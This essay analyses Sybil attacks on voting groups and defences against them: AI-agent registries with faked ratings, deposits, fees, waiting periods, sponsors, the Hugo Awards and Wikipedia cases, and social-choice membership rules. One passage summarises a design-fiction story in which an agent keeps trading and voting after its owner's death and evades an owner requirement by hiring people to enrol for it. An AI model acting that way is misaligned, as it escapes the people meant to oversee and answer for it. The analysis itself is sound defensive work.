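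Generated images of documents threaten any issuer that accepts a photograph of a passport. They don't work against a state wallet, which relies on a digital signature rather than the document's appearance. A forger would instead have to use a false birth certificate to persuade an official to issue a genuine credential.

The Orb requires an eye in front of it. Ford reports that attackers have fooled some recognition systems with patterned contact lenses. Unless they control the device, they must do this separately for each enrolment. AI could fake a video of the crowd at a pseudonym party, but it could not fake the people counted by a witness who attends.

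Better checks on enrolment also make real people's credentials more valuable to anyone who runs software. According to EconoTimes, World argues that websites will want limits per person because the number of AI agents could keep growing while the number of humans remains finite. *Clear Human Web* would allow a person to lend their tokens to a program within their own quota. This would not distort a vote count, because the person and the program would share one ballot. But it would also let people rent out their credentials, as they did on Idena, and no check of a person's face or documents at enrolment can prevent that.

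### Groups of AI agents

AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, now have registers of their own. ERC-8004 is a standard for blockchain registers that give agents identities and collect ratings of their work, so agents with no shared history can decide whether to deal with each other. Anyone can register an agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 until 13 May.

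| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores the flagged reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those were removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
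| Median cost of faking a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but it can only compare blockchain addresses, and an owner can open another address. At the median prices, 181 false ratings would cost about $10 on Ethereum and 50 cents on Base. The flagged reviewers seem to act together, but Gitcoin's experience suggests that some may be independent. Even so, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the ratings in their present form can't serve as a guide to trust.

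These are ratings, not votes, but the registrations show what would happen if each agent had a vote. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, almost half the total, in batches of up to 182. The top 1% of owners' wallets held 58.5% of the agents, enough to pass any motion that needed a simple majority. Most of the agents had no working service behind them.

One remedy is to count the humans behind the agents. Each agent would carry a tag derived from its owner's proof of personhood, and the group would accept one vote per tag, so an owner with a thousand agents would have the same influence as an owner with one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* relies on the same idea in its proposal to tie each agent to a human principal. This remedy is only as reliable as the proof of personhood, and it assumes that the group exists to serve the owners.

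The tie also has to end when the owner dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction, imagines agents that pay for their own computing and continue to trade after their owners have died or lost the keys. Such an agent could also keep voting, much as the nephew did in his late aunt's name. Credentials that expire, like Ford's tokens, would stop it at the next renewal. The story's invented standard requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir, but an agent gets round it by hiring people to enrol on its behalf. The story is not evidence of what agents will do, but Idena's operators hired people for the same purpose.

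The other remedy is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it misbehaves. This requires no human identity, so it suits a group that can't or doesn't want to find out who owns each agent. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that such deposits may be enough for lower-risk uses. They also found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI and agents were final, so a group adopting either remedy would be relying on standards that may still change.

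If each identity requires a deposit, a thousand copies cost a thousand times as much as one, but each copy can still be cheap because an agent that appears honest gets its money back. With a deposit of $1,000, a 30-day vote and interest at 5% a year, each extra identity costs about $4 in lost interest, and 181 of them cost $744. Anyone with enough capital for the deposits can pay that, which brings back votes in proportion to wealth.

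Deposits also work only if somebody can prove an offence. If an agent gets a calculation wrong, another machine can repeat the work and show the error. But nobody can tell from two identical ballots whether they came from copies under one owner or from separate agents that agree. Deposits are therefore better suited to policing agents' work than to deciding how many votes they should have. For a group of human owners, counting owners is the better rule, even though it depends on enrolment.

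Neither remedy settles what to do if some AI systems are owed votes in their own right. Shulman and Bostrom consider such minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If every copy of a digital mind had an equal vote, whoever could make the most copies could control an election. In an association of 100 members, one member who made 100 copies of itself would control 101 of the 200 votes.

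The usual definition of a Sybil doesn't settle whether copies of a mind should count as separate voters. Two accounts run by one human are duplicates, but two running copies of a mind might each have their own experiences and interests, and come to disagree. A group could limit copying, but this would restrict a freedom that its human members have when they raise children. It could instead divide the original's one vote among its copies, but a copy that had formed its own opinions over years apart would still have only a small fraction of a vote. Both rules also require a record of who copied whom. A copy that applied for membership without revealing its origin would pose the same problem as a person applying again with a second email address.

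## Waiting periods, fees, work and sponsors

Most groups can't check whether two applicants are the same person, so they ask each applicant to pay a fee, do some work, wait a few months or find an existing member to sponsor them. None of these requirements shows that the applicant is someone new, but each makes an extra identity harder to get. How much a requirement protects the group depends on whether someone with 41 names has to meet it 41 times.

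### What an extra identity costs

Suppose that joining a group costs a fee *F* and takes *h* hours of work, that an attacker values an hour at *w*, and that new members wait *T* months for a vote. Then *k* fakes cost

*C*(*k*) = *k*(*F* + *wh*),

and they can all vote after *T* months, however many there are. The fee and the work grow with *k*. The wait does not, because 41 names can wait at the same time as easily as one.

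The wait does give members time to notice something odd. If each fake has a chance *p* of attracting attention before it can vote, the chance that at least one of *k* fakes does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which also grows with *k*.

Suppose the village association charges £20, asks newcomers to spend five hours at home typing up old minutes, and makes them wait three months. In the table, an hour is worth £12 and *p* is 2%. The last three rows show how many fake members are needed to pass a motion that 30 of 100 members support, at thresholds of one half, two-thirds and three-quarters.

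| Fakes | Fees | Work | Total cost | Wait | Chance that members notice at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 5 hours | £80 | 3 months | 2% |
| 41 | £820 | 205 hours | £3,280 | 3 months | 56% |
| 111 | £2,220 | 555 hours | £8,880 | 3 months | 89% |
| 181 | £3,620 | 905 hours | £14,480 | 3 months | 97% |

Removing one fake member achieves little if the association stops there. The attacker can expect to lose 2% of the names and can make up for it by registering 42 instead of 41. The waiting period protects the group only if finding one fake leads the secretary to check everyone else who joined that spring.

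To deter an attacker who would gain *G* from the vote and needs *k* fake identities to win it, each identity must cost more than *G*/*k*. If a property developer would gain £20,000 from the sale of the hall and needs 41 fakes, each identity must cost at least £488. At a three-quarters threshold the developer needs 181 fakes, so a price of £111 is enough. But at that threshold 34 fakes can block a motion that all 100 members support, so deterring someone who would gain £20,000 by blocking it requires a price of £589. Genuine applicants would have to pay these prices too, and few people would spend £500 to help run a village hall.

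### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Letting people take new names for free has drawbacks for a group. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters gain nothing. Each round, a fraction α of the population leaves and newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up a name's history, but anyone can also drop a name and return under a new one for free.

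If names were permanent, people would cooperate, because a cheat's next partner would retaliate. If people can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The whole population could threaten to stop cooperating for good after any offence, but then a single mistake or malicious person would end cooperation for everyone. A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues", which means that established members cheat them often enough that nobody wants to become a newcomer again.

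Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than this. The average gain per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the population leaves each round, and 11% if a fifth leaves. Honest newcomers owe these dues too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick quote a press report about an impostor who exchanged messages for months with an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After the deception came out, many parents stopped posting. Members agreed to give a coordinator information that would confirm they were parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

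The model describes people who use one name after another, whereas a Sybil attacker uses many at once. A member expelled for misconduct has to wait again under each new name, but an attacker with 41 names can go through all 41 waiting periods at the same time. Dues in money or work deter both kinds of people.

Waiting periods also keep honest new members from voting. In an association of 100 members where 20 leave and 20 join each year, a three-month wait leaves about five members without a vote at any time, and a one-year wait leaves 20.

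A fee avoids that but excludes people who can't afford it. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, people stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times as much to the poor as to the rich. Cooperation is worth at most 10 over a typical stay, so no poor person would pay more than that to join. But because money matters so much less to the rich, a fee has to be over 100 to outweigh the extra 1 a rich person gains by cheating once. The fee that works best overall may therefore shut out some of the poor and still not stop the richest from cheating.

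Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is for an issuer to give each person only one anonymous name in each community. Newcomers with such a name could be trusted from the start, but the issuer needs a proof of personhood to know who has already received one.

### The Hugo Awards

Voting in the Hugo Awards requires a paid membership of the World Science Fiction Society, so each fake voter costs a fee. In 2024, someone paid this fee several hundred times, and the administrators struck out 377 of 3,813 ballots. The Guardian reported the fraud in *2024 Hugo Awards Organisers Reveal Thousands Spent on Fraudulent Votes* (2024). At £45 each, for example, 377 memberships would cost £16,965.

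Locus' *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting* (2024) reports 3,436 valid ballots, more than double the previous year's 1,674, so the number of ballots alone would not have revealed the scheme. The buyer paid for the memberships but took little care with the names, some of which ran in alphabetical or numerical order. The votes were also alike, and Glasgow 2024 found the pattern of support for one finalist "startlingly and obviously different" from that for any other, that year or in any earlier year when members of the team had run the final ballot. The fakes were much easier to catch than the 2% chance in the table would suggest, because finding one strange name led to others.

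The administrators removed the votes but did not disqualify the finalist. They had no evidence against the finalist, and a disqualification would have set a precedent that let anyone eliminate a rival by buying obviously fake votes for them.

Voters had to take much of this on trust, because the awards had no independent audit system and Glasgow 2024 published the totals but not the raw data, citing ballot secrecy and data protection rules.

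The World Science Fiction Society (WSFS) protects its rules better than its prizes, because a change to its constitution must pass at one year's Business Meeting and be ratified at the next. File 770's *Report of Glasgow 2024 Second Main Business Meeting on Sunday* (2024) uses "passed" for amendments that have cleared only the first vote. WSFS has published the list of business that the 2025 meeting sent on to 2026 for ratification.

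The two meetings belong to different conventions, each with its own members, so an attacker would have to buy *k* memberships twice. Here the delay does raise the cost of each fake member. It also gives opponents a year to notice the attack and gather support. If a meeting is held in person, someone must also attend to cast each vote. An attacker targeting an award has to win only once, because there is no second vote.

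The 377 memberships were apparently not meant for changing the rules. In July 2024 the convention held a vote, not binding on the Business Meeting, on whether to add two film categories to the awards. Members rejected the idea by 727 to 533, according to Glasgow 2024's *Hugo Awards – Consultative Vote*. From the Heart of Europe's *The 2024 Consultative Vote on Two New Hugo Categories* reports that none of the 377 tried to take part. But the vote opened three days after the administrators had announced the fraud, so whoever held the memberships already knew they were useless.

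### Wikipedia's arbitration elections

English Wikipedia requires work from its voters. Its Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers, settles the most serious disputes between editors. Nine seats were open in the committee's 2025 election, and voting ran from 18 November to 1 December (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*).

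Under Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee Election/Rules*, a voter's account must meet these conditions:

- its owner registered it before 1 October;
- it had made 150 edits to articles by 1 November;
- ten of its edits, on any kind of page, date from the year before 1 November and are still live;
- no site-wide block is in force against it when its owner votes.

Bots can't vote. A single named account has to meet all the conditions, so an operator must make 150 edits with each account. At two minutes per edit, that takes five hours per account and 205 hours for 41 accounts, the same as in the village association.

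The conditions for voting used to be easier to meet. According to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee Elections December 2018*, an editor could register as late as 27 October for a vote that began on 20 November, and did not need any recent edits. Someone with a stock of qualified accounts could therefore leave them idle for years and still vote with them. Each account now needs ten edits a year. For 41 accounts, that is only 410 edits, or about 14 hours' work, but it means every account has to be visibly active each year.

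A script draws up the list of eligible voters, and scrutineers then look for people who have voted twice. Under Wikipedia's *Instructions for scrutineers* (2020), they can see technical data about every ballot, the kind that the CheckUser tool uses to link accounts to one person. They can strike out a ballot, and their decision is final. The public log shows that a ballot was struck out, but not which scrutineer did it.

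Duplicate votes can be innocent. Some people are allowed a second account, for instance as staff, and if they vote from both, the voting software doesn't remove the earlier ballot. The scrutineers have to remove it by hand. They aren't allowed to search the data for other misconduct, but if they come across any, they pass it to the editors who normally deal with it.

These checks work best against an operator who runs every account from the same place. Using a different device and connection for each account would make the checks less effective, but would also make each fake account more expensive.

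### Cut-off dates

Limiting the vote to people who joined before a proposal was announced is a stronger barrier to late fake members than any fee. Suppose that on 1 May someone proposes selling the village hall, with a vote on 1 June. If everyone on the register on 1 June can vote, both sides have a month to sign up people, real or fake. With a cut-off of 1 January, nobody who hears of the proposal in May can add a voter, however much they are willing to pay.

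The cut-off does nothing about names registered before it. The person who proposes the sale knows about it before anyone else and can register 41 names in December. The cut-off then stops only the other side from responding, and it also excludes anyone who moved to the village in February and wants to keep the hall. Regular elections have predictable deadlines, so anyone who wants to influence Wikipedia's November vote can look up the October deadline a year ahead.

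An attacker can also keep a stock of names before knowing how they will be used. The cost depends on whether membership has to be renewed. With an annual subscription of £20, keeping 41 names for five years costs £4,100. If members pay £20 once and stay on the register for life, the same names cost £820 and can be used in any later dispute. A cut-off date works better when names are expensive to keep as well as to create.

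The group also has to set the cutoff date by a standing rule, such as requiring six months' membership on the day a motion is announced. A committee that picks a new date for each vote can check when people joined and choose the electorate it prefers.

### Debian's developers

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. It charges no fee, but becoming a full member, called a developer, usually takes months and requires help from existing developers.

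Applicants to Debian need a cryptographic key signed by existing developers, normally two. The signers meet the applicant, check an identity document and confirm that the key belongs to them. Applicants also need a recommendation from a developer who knows their work. Most have already prepared software packages through a sponsor, a developer who reviews each package and uploads it for them. An application manager then tests the applicant's knowledge of Debian's principles, procedures and technical standards, and the project's account managers make the final decision.

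Someone who wanted 41 fake developers would need 41 convincing documents, 41 recommendations and 41 records of useful work, and would have to meet a different developer under each name. All of this grows with *k*, and the attacker cannot simply buy most of it. But a signature on a key shows only that a name matches a document, so the check is weaker against someone with two official identities.

Debian needs this strict admission because a small group could otherwise capture its votes. Under its constitution, each developer has one vote in project leader elections and on general resolutions, which decide questions for the whole project. Amending the constitution takes a three-to-one majority, and the quorum is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers. With 1,000 developers, 48 could amend the constitution if no more than 15 opposed them.

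Delegates appointed by the leader decide who becomes a developer and whom to expel. The leader cannot make these decisions directly; according to the constitution, this is to avoid concentrating power over membership. But developers can overrule a delegate by general resolution, which takes only a simple majority. On paper, a bloc with just over half the votes could therefore capture the project in two steps, though it would have to overrule the delegates in a public vote.

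A sponsorship rule can also make a larger number of fakes take longer to admit, which a waiting period alone cannot do. Suppose every applicant to an association needs one sponsor, and each member may sponsor one applicant a year. A cheat can admit one fake in the first year. The cheat and the fake can admit two more in the second, and the number of identities the cheat controls doubles every year. Reaching 41 fakes takes six years, and reaching 181 takes eight. The limit barely restricts honest members, since the association could still double in size each year. It fails if the cheat can persuade honest members to sponsor strangers, because the cheat can then add fakes faster.

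### A design that relies on a fee

*TwoStepDemocracy* (Verlaan and Pouwelse, 2026) describes a prototype that relies on price alone. It lets users decide how to change software that no company runs. They first vote on which problems matter. A developer can then submit a solution and name a price, which may be zero. The solution succeeds if enough users vote for it and voluntary pledges cover the price.

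To open an account, a user creates a cryptographic key and pays 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin), or $30 at the rate of $60,000 per bitcoin that Verlaan and Pouwelse use. The payment includes a code computed from the user's public key, so nobody else can claim it. Accounts expire after a set period, which makes it expensive to keep many of them.

Each account has one vote, and pledging money to a solution adds none. Verlaan and Pouwelse conclude that money "never buys more voting power". This is true of pledges, but registration fees do buy votes, at $1,230 for 41 accounts and $5,430 for 181. Verlaan and Pouwelse acknowledge that a wealthy attacker could open several accounts and that people could share them, but consider the protection adequate because the votes concern software and not the government of a state. If the software manages people's savings, however, a harmful change could be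 worth far more than $5,430 to whoever wrote it.

The need for funding does not stop such an attacker, who can ask for no payment, or ask for one and pledge the money to themselves. Only the vote can stop them, and Verlaan and Pouwelse let each community set the voting threshold.

They also leave open what to do with the fees, but mention redistributing them as one possibility. Sharing them equally among all accounts would be a mistake, because an attacker with 41 accounts would pay 41 fees and collect 41 shares. If every account renewed at the same time, the fakes would cost nothing. Friedman and Resnick consider a similar scheme, which works in their model because a cheat who keeps changing names pays many fees but collects only one share at a time. If the fees were instead spent on something all users need, such as storage, the attacker would still have to pay for each fake account.

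The prototype shows that the payments and votes can work together in software. Verlaan and Pouwelse tested registration on a private copy of the Bitcoin system, and they say only a larger study with real users could show whether a community would govern itself well this way.

### When AI can do the qualifying work

AI lowers the cost of the work, *wh*, but doesn't change the fee or the wait. If a program can make 150 acceptable Wikipedia edits for £2 of computing, qualifying 41 accounts costs £82 instead of £2,460 (205 hours at £12). If Wikipedia required 1,500 edits, the attacker's bill would rise only to £820, while an honest editor working by hand would need 50 hours to earn a vote.

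Programs already do much of the work that software projects have used to judge newcomers. Verlaan and Pouwelse report that the coding assistant on GitHub, the largest site for shared software projects, can now write changes, submit them for review and run tests. In October 2025 GitHub began planning for ten times its existing capacity, and by February 2026 it was planning for 30 times. It later tightened its usage limits and temporarily stopped accepting new customers for several paid plans. Verlaan and Pouwelse also used AI to draft code and tests for their prototype, and reviewed the code before accepting it. These examples show that a record of useful contributions no longer implies months of somebody's time, though they are not evidence of fake contributors.

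The group's members still have to spend time reviewing the work. When an applicant spent 20 hours on a package and a developer spent one hour checking it, the requirement took far more of an attacker's time than of the project's. If a program writes the package in minutes, 41 fake applicants take 41 hours of the developers' time and almost none of the attacker's. Many projects have little time to spare. Verlaan and Pouwelse cite a study of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, in which 16% had been abandoned by their core developers and fewer than half of those had found new ones. A large number of good applications could therefore delay honest newcomers even if the developers eventually caught every fake.

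Limiting each account to a few submissions does not help if accounts are free, because an attacker can open more. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* makes this general point about rate limits in a setting where generative models can produce plausible text almost for free.

AI also makes fakes harder to notice. The Hugo attacker used numbered names to save effort, but a language model could have supplied 377 unrelated names in a few seconds, along with ballots that differed in every category but one. Wikipedia's ban on bots is easy to apply to accounts declared as bots, but not to a program that edits through an ordinary account. AI weakens the Hugo scrutineers' technical checks less, because they depend on where a ballot came from.

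Sponsors are useful only if they know something about an applicant that a program couldn't imitate. A developer who has exchanged friendly messages and good code with someone for a year may have been dealing with a program the whole time, and one operator could maintain 41 such relationships at once. Because programs can write packages, Debian's review of work now matters less than its in-person meetings, where applicants must show a passport. An operator could still hire someone with a passport to attend.

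## Members who vote on members

Debian's sponsors can vouch for an applicant because the project already recognises them as developers. A group with no recognised members has only people's opinions about who belongs. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, ask how to turn those opinions into a single list of members. A "J" can be a member of a nationality, a profession or a club. The answer can matter in law. For example, if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, somebody has to decide who is a Sikh.

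Suppose a society has *n* people, and let *J*<sub>*i*</sub> be the set of people whom person *i* considers members, which may or may not include *i*. A *collective identity function* takes these *n* sets and returns one set, the official list. For example, five villagers might hold these opinions about who belongs to the village association:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
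| Ann's opinion | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ben's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cara's opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dan's opinion | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Eve's opinion | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Total "yes" | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone agrees about Ann. Dan considers himself a member but nobody else does. Eve doesn't think she belongs, although Ann does.

### You belong if you say so

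The *liberal rule* accepts what people say about themselves, so Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan are members and Eve is not. Kasher and Rubinstein derive it from five axioms:

- Someone whom everyone names is a member, and someone whom nobody names is not (consensus).
- Two people in mirror-image positions get the same answer (symmetry).
- Gaining a supporter never costs anyone their membership, and losing one never earns it (monotonicity).
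- If the rest of the list stays the same, a person's membership depends only on opinions about that person (independence).
- If anyone claims to be a member, the list is not empty, and if anyone denies it, the list does not include everybody (the liberal principle).

On its own, the last axiom seems much weaker than the liberal rule, since it only excludes two extreme lists. Combined with the other axioms, though, it guarantees Dan's membership. Suppose a rule left Dan out. Now change the other opinions so that Dan and everyone on the list name only themselves, and the rest name nobody. Consensus keeps the rest off the list. Dan and the people on it are in identical positions, so symmetry includes all of them or none. The liberal principle forbids an empty list, so all of them are members, including Dan. But nobody's opinion of Dan has changed, and neither has the rest of the list, so independence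 requires that he still be out, which is a contradiction.

The contradiction applies to anyone who claims to belong. By monotonicity, someone who is excluded despite having other supporters would still be excluded after losing them, which puts that person in Dan's position. Sung and Dimitrov later showed, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, that three of the five axioms are enough.

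Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, derives the liberal rule in another way. An association open to adults who live in the village could vote separately on who is an adult and who is a resident, then combine the lists, or it could vote once on who is both. Under majority rule, these methods can give different results. If one of three voters thinks an applicant is both, another thinks the applicant is only an adult, and the third thinks the applicant is only a resident, the applicant passes each separate vote by two to one but loses the combined vote. Miller shows that the liberal rule is the only one that treats people alike, responds to their opinions, and avoids such conflicts whether the conditions are joined by "and" or by "or".

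### Dictators and oligarchs

Under the dictatorial rule, one person's list decides who is a member. If Ann is the dictator and she lists herself, Ben and Eve, then those three are the members, even if Eve disagrees.

Kasher and Rubinstein suppose everyone agrees that some people belong and some don't, so every opinion, and the final list, must include somebody and leave somebody out. They keep the consensus axiom and strengthen independence, so that a person's membership depends only on opinions about that person. Only a dictatorship satisfies both axioms. Majority rule fails because, in a group of three, each person might name a different pair. Each person then gets two of the three votes, so the list includes everybody even though every voter left someone out.

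*A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) states that a method must either be dictatorial or violate one of the two axioms. An association with room for everyone doesn't face this choice, because a list of the whole village is an acceptable answer. Kasher and Rubinstein warn against treating their theorems as recommendations and call their analysis a purely logical exercise.

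Their oligarchic rule is for a slightly different problem, in which people sort the whole society into any number of classes. A fixed set of oligarchs decides, and two people are in the same class only if every oligarch puts them together. Suppose Ann and Ben are the oligarchs. They both class themselves as members and Dan as an outsider, but one of them accepts Cara and rejects Eve, while the other does the reverse. The result is four classes, with Ann and Ben together and each of the others alone. If the members are the class that both oligarchs accept, the association consists of Ann and Ben.

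### Agreement from a set number of people

Most clubs want something between self-declaration and rule by a few. *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998) describes a family of rules with one adjustable number, *s*. The group accepts what a person says about themselves if at least *s* people agree, counting that person. Otherwise, it adopts the opposite view. Getting onto a ballot often works similarly: a candidate needs a certain number of supporters but not a majority.

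When *s* is 1, this is the liberal rule. When *s* is 2, Dan drops out because nobody else names him, leaving Ann, Ben and Cara. When *s* is 3, a majority of five, only Ann and Ben remain.

These are the only rules that satisfy symmetry, monotonicity, full independence and a further axiom called duality, which requires the same result whether people are asked who belongs or who doesn't. A club has good reason to reject duality, because it may want three people to support a claim to membership but let anyone decline on their own word.

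The general form of these *consent rules* therefore has two quotas. Someone who claims membership needs *s* supporters, and someone who denies it stays out if *t* people agree, counting that person in both cases. A voluntary association would set *t* at 1. Cho and Moreno-Ternero (2024), in *On reaching social consent*, derive the family of consent rules from symmetry and two other axioms, without assuming duality.

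Yang and Dimitrov (2016) explain in *How hard is it to control a group?* that the rule is monotonic only if *s* + *t* is at most *n* + 2. Suppose that both quotas are 4 in a society of five, and that two people name Eve while three, including Eve, do not. Eve is a member because only three people object and excluding her takes four. If she then claims membership, she has three supporters but needs four, so she is no longer a member.

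Samet and Schmeidler also examine the principle that only members should decide who is a member. It can be stated without circularity as a requirement that, once the list of members is settled, changing outsiders' opinions of those members would not change the list. Combined with monotonicity, independence and duality, this requirement again leaves only the liberal rule. A group that wants its members alone to decide who belongs must therefore give up one of the other three axioms or admit anyone who asks.

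### Starting from a core

Kasher had earlier proposed building the list in steps. It starts with the people whom everyone names, then adds anyone named by somebody already on the list, until there is nobody left to add. Here the list starts with Ann. She names Ben and Eve, and Ben names Cara, so everyone but Dan is a member. Kasher considered this fair because all opinions count equally at the start and each new member may bring a new view of what it means to belong.

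*Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu, 2006) compares this *consensus-start* rule with a *liberal-start* rule, which begins with everyone who claims membership and expands in the same way. In the village, the liberal-start rule begins with the four who name themselves and then adds Eve, so all five are members.

Dimitrov and colleagues show that the consensus-start rule is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. The first is consensus, and the second gives equal weight to the opinions of all accepted members. The third makes an outsider's opinion irrelevant, except when the outsider is the only person who does not name someone, because the outsider's agreement would then complete a consensus.

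### Two fakes that vouch for each other

Now suppose that someone adds two fake villagers, Fay and Gus. They name only themselves and each other, and no real villager names either of them. The majority threshold rises to four because there are now seven opinions, while the quota in the consent rule stays at two. The table applies the rules of Kasher and Rubinstein and their successors to this case. They study what real people think of one another, so the table's results are not their theorems.

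| Rule | Members before the fakes | Are the fakes admitted? | Genuine members afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan | Yes | No change |
| Dictator (Ann) | Ann, Ben, Eve | No | No change |
| Oligarchs (Ann and Ben) | Ann, Ben | No | No change |
| Consent, both quotas 2 | Ann, Ben, Cara | Yes | No change |
| Majority | Ann, Ben | No | Ann |
| Consensus start | Ann, Ben, Cara, Eve | No | Nobody |
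| Liberal start | All five | Yes | No change |

Inventing more people doesn't change the result under the dictatorial and oligarchic rules, because those rules name the people whose opinions count. How well this protects the group depends on whether Ann and Ben were good choices.

Under a consent rule with a fixed quota, an attacker needs only *s* fakes to get them all admitted, however large the society is. If a town of 10,000 people required five supporters, five fakes could support one another. In the village, majority rule would require six fakes, enough to outnumber the genuine villagers. A real person could also use fakes to get in. Dan needs one fake when the quota is two, and four to win a majority.

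Majority rule keeps Fay and Gus out, but they can still affect who else is a member. They remove Ben by increasing the group from five people to seven, because his three supporters are then no longer a majority. If the two fakes named Cara as well as themselves, she would have four votes and become a member.

The consensus-start rule fares worst. Fay and Gus don't name Ann, so nobody has everyone's support and there is no core to expand from. A single fake that named nobody would have the same effect. Erdélyi, Reger and Yang (2017), in *The Complexity of Bribery and Control in Group Identification*, study this weakness with added people who have opinions of their own. They also prove that adding people can never remove anyone under the liberal-start rule, but that rule admits every fake.

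If the fakes named Ann, the core would survive, but the fakes would stay out only until an accepted member named one of them. Fay would then bring in Gus, and Gus could bring in any number of others. Even Eve could let them in, although she doesn't consider herself a member.

Some clubs admit people by secret ballot and let a single "black ball" exclude an applicant. A fake applicant is unlikely to get in, because any suspicious member can exclude it, but one that does get in can exclude everyone who applies later. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024) mentions an unsourced report that larger Masonic lodges require two black balls, in which case two fake members would be enough to do this.

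### Why a hard calculation is no defence

Yang and Dimitrov study how hard it is to rig such a list. In their model, an outsider wants certain people to become members and may add up to *k* individuals from a fixed pool, each with known opinions. For every consent rule in which *s* is at least 2, choosing the right individuals is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Erdélyi and colleagues extend the analysis to bribery and to keeping people out. They suggest that consent rules resist strategic behaviour better than the rules that expand from a core.

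This difficulty doesn't protect a group from Sybils. The calculation is hard because each person in the pool supports only some of the attacker's candidates, so the attacker has to find a combination of people that covers every candidate. An attacker who invents the people can make all of them support every candidate. Yang and Dimitrov found that even with a fixed pool, the problem becomes manageable when the attacker wants only a few people admitted.

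### When new members become voters

The rules described so far are applied once to produce a single list of members. In a club that holds regular elections, this year's new members help choose next year's. *Voting for Voters* (Shalev, Maschler and Barberà, 1998) models a society with fixed founders, a fixed set of candidates and an election at the start of each period. Members may vote for as many candidates as they like, and one vote is enough to admit a candidate. Members care about who else will be in the society while they belong to it.

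Suppose Ann is the only founder of a club that will last three years. Having Ben as a member is worth 3 a year to her. But Ben will admit Cara as soon as he has a vote, and Cara's presence makes Ann worse off by 5 a year.

| When Ann admits Ben | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

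Ann does best by waiting until the last year to admit her friend Ben, when he will have no chance to vote. If Cara made Ann worse off by less than 3 a year, Ann would admit Ben at once and accept the consequences.

Members may also hurry to admit someone they don't like because they need that person's vote, a case Shalev and colleagues describe. In a club of four that admits people by majority, two members might want Eve while the other two oppose her. If one of the opponents likes Finn, and Finn likes Eve, Eve's supporters can help elect Finn this year, even if they dislike Finn, and then admit Eve by three votes to two. A bloc can plan ahead in the same way to admit enough allies to amend the charter.

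### Growth that everyone wants and nobody votes for

In *Dynamic Voting in Clubs* (1999), Kevin Roberts studies clubs whose current members decide by majority how large the club will be in the next period. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin generalise the problem in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In both models a club may refuse a change that most of its members would like, because the change would give power to people who want further changes.

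For example, a rowing club has five members. Four people have applied to join, and they have ten friends who would like to join after them. The table shows how much a year in the club is worth to each person at each club size. Nobody can expel anyone, and new members can vote from their second year.

| | 5 members | 9 members | 19 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the founders | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| The fifth founder | 4 | 6 | 8 |
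| The four applicants | — | 6 | 8 |

Working backward through the three sizes predicts the outcome. A club of 19 has nobody left to admit, so it stays as it is. In a club of nine, the four newcomers and the fifth founder have five votes, enough to admit the ten friends. The founders therefore know that a club of nine will grow to 19 after a year.

Four of them would get 6 in the first year and 1 in every later year. Over ten years that comes to 15, compared with 40 if the club stays at five. So they vote against the applicants, and the club stays at five although every member would prefer nine. A founder who planned to leave after a year would vote to admit them.

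A longer wait before newcomers can vote helps only people who don't expect to stay long. With one extra year, the four founders would get 6 a year for two years before the crowd arrived. Accepting that is worthwhile for someone who expects to stay three years (a total of 13 against 12) but not four (14 against 16).

A stricter admission rule works better. If admission took more than two-thirds of the votes, the ten friends would need seven votes out of nine but would get only five. Nine would then be a stable size, so all five founders would vote to admit the first four applicants. As with two-step capture, this works only if lowering the threshold also takes more than two-thirds of the votes.

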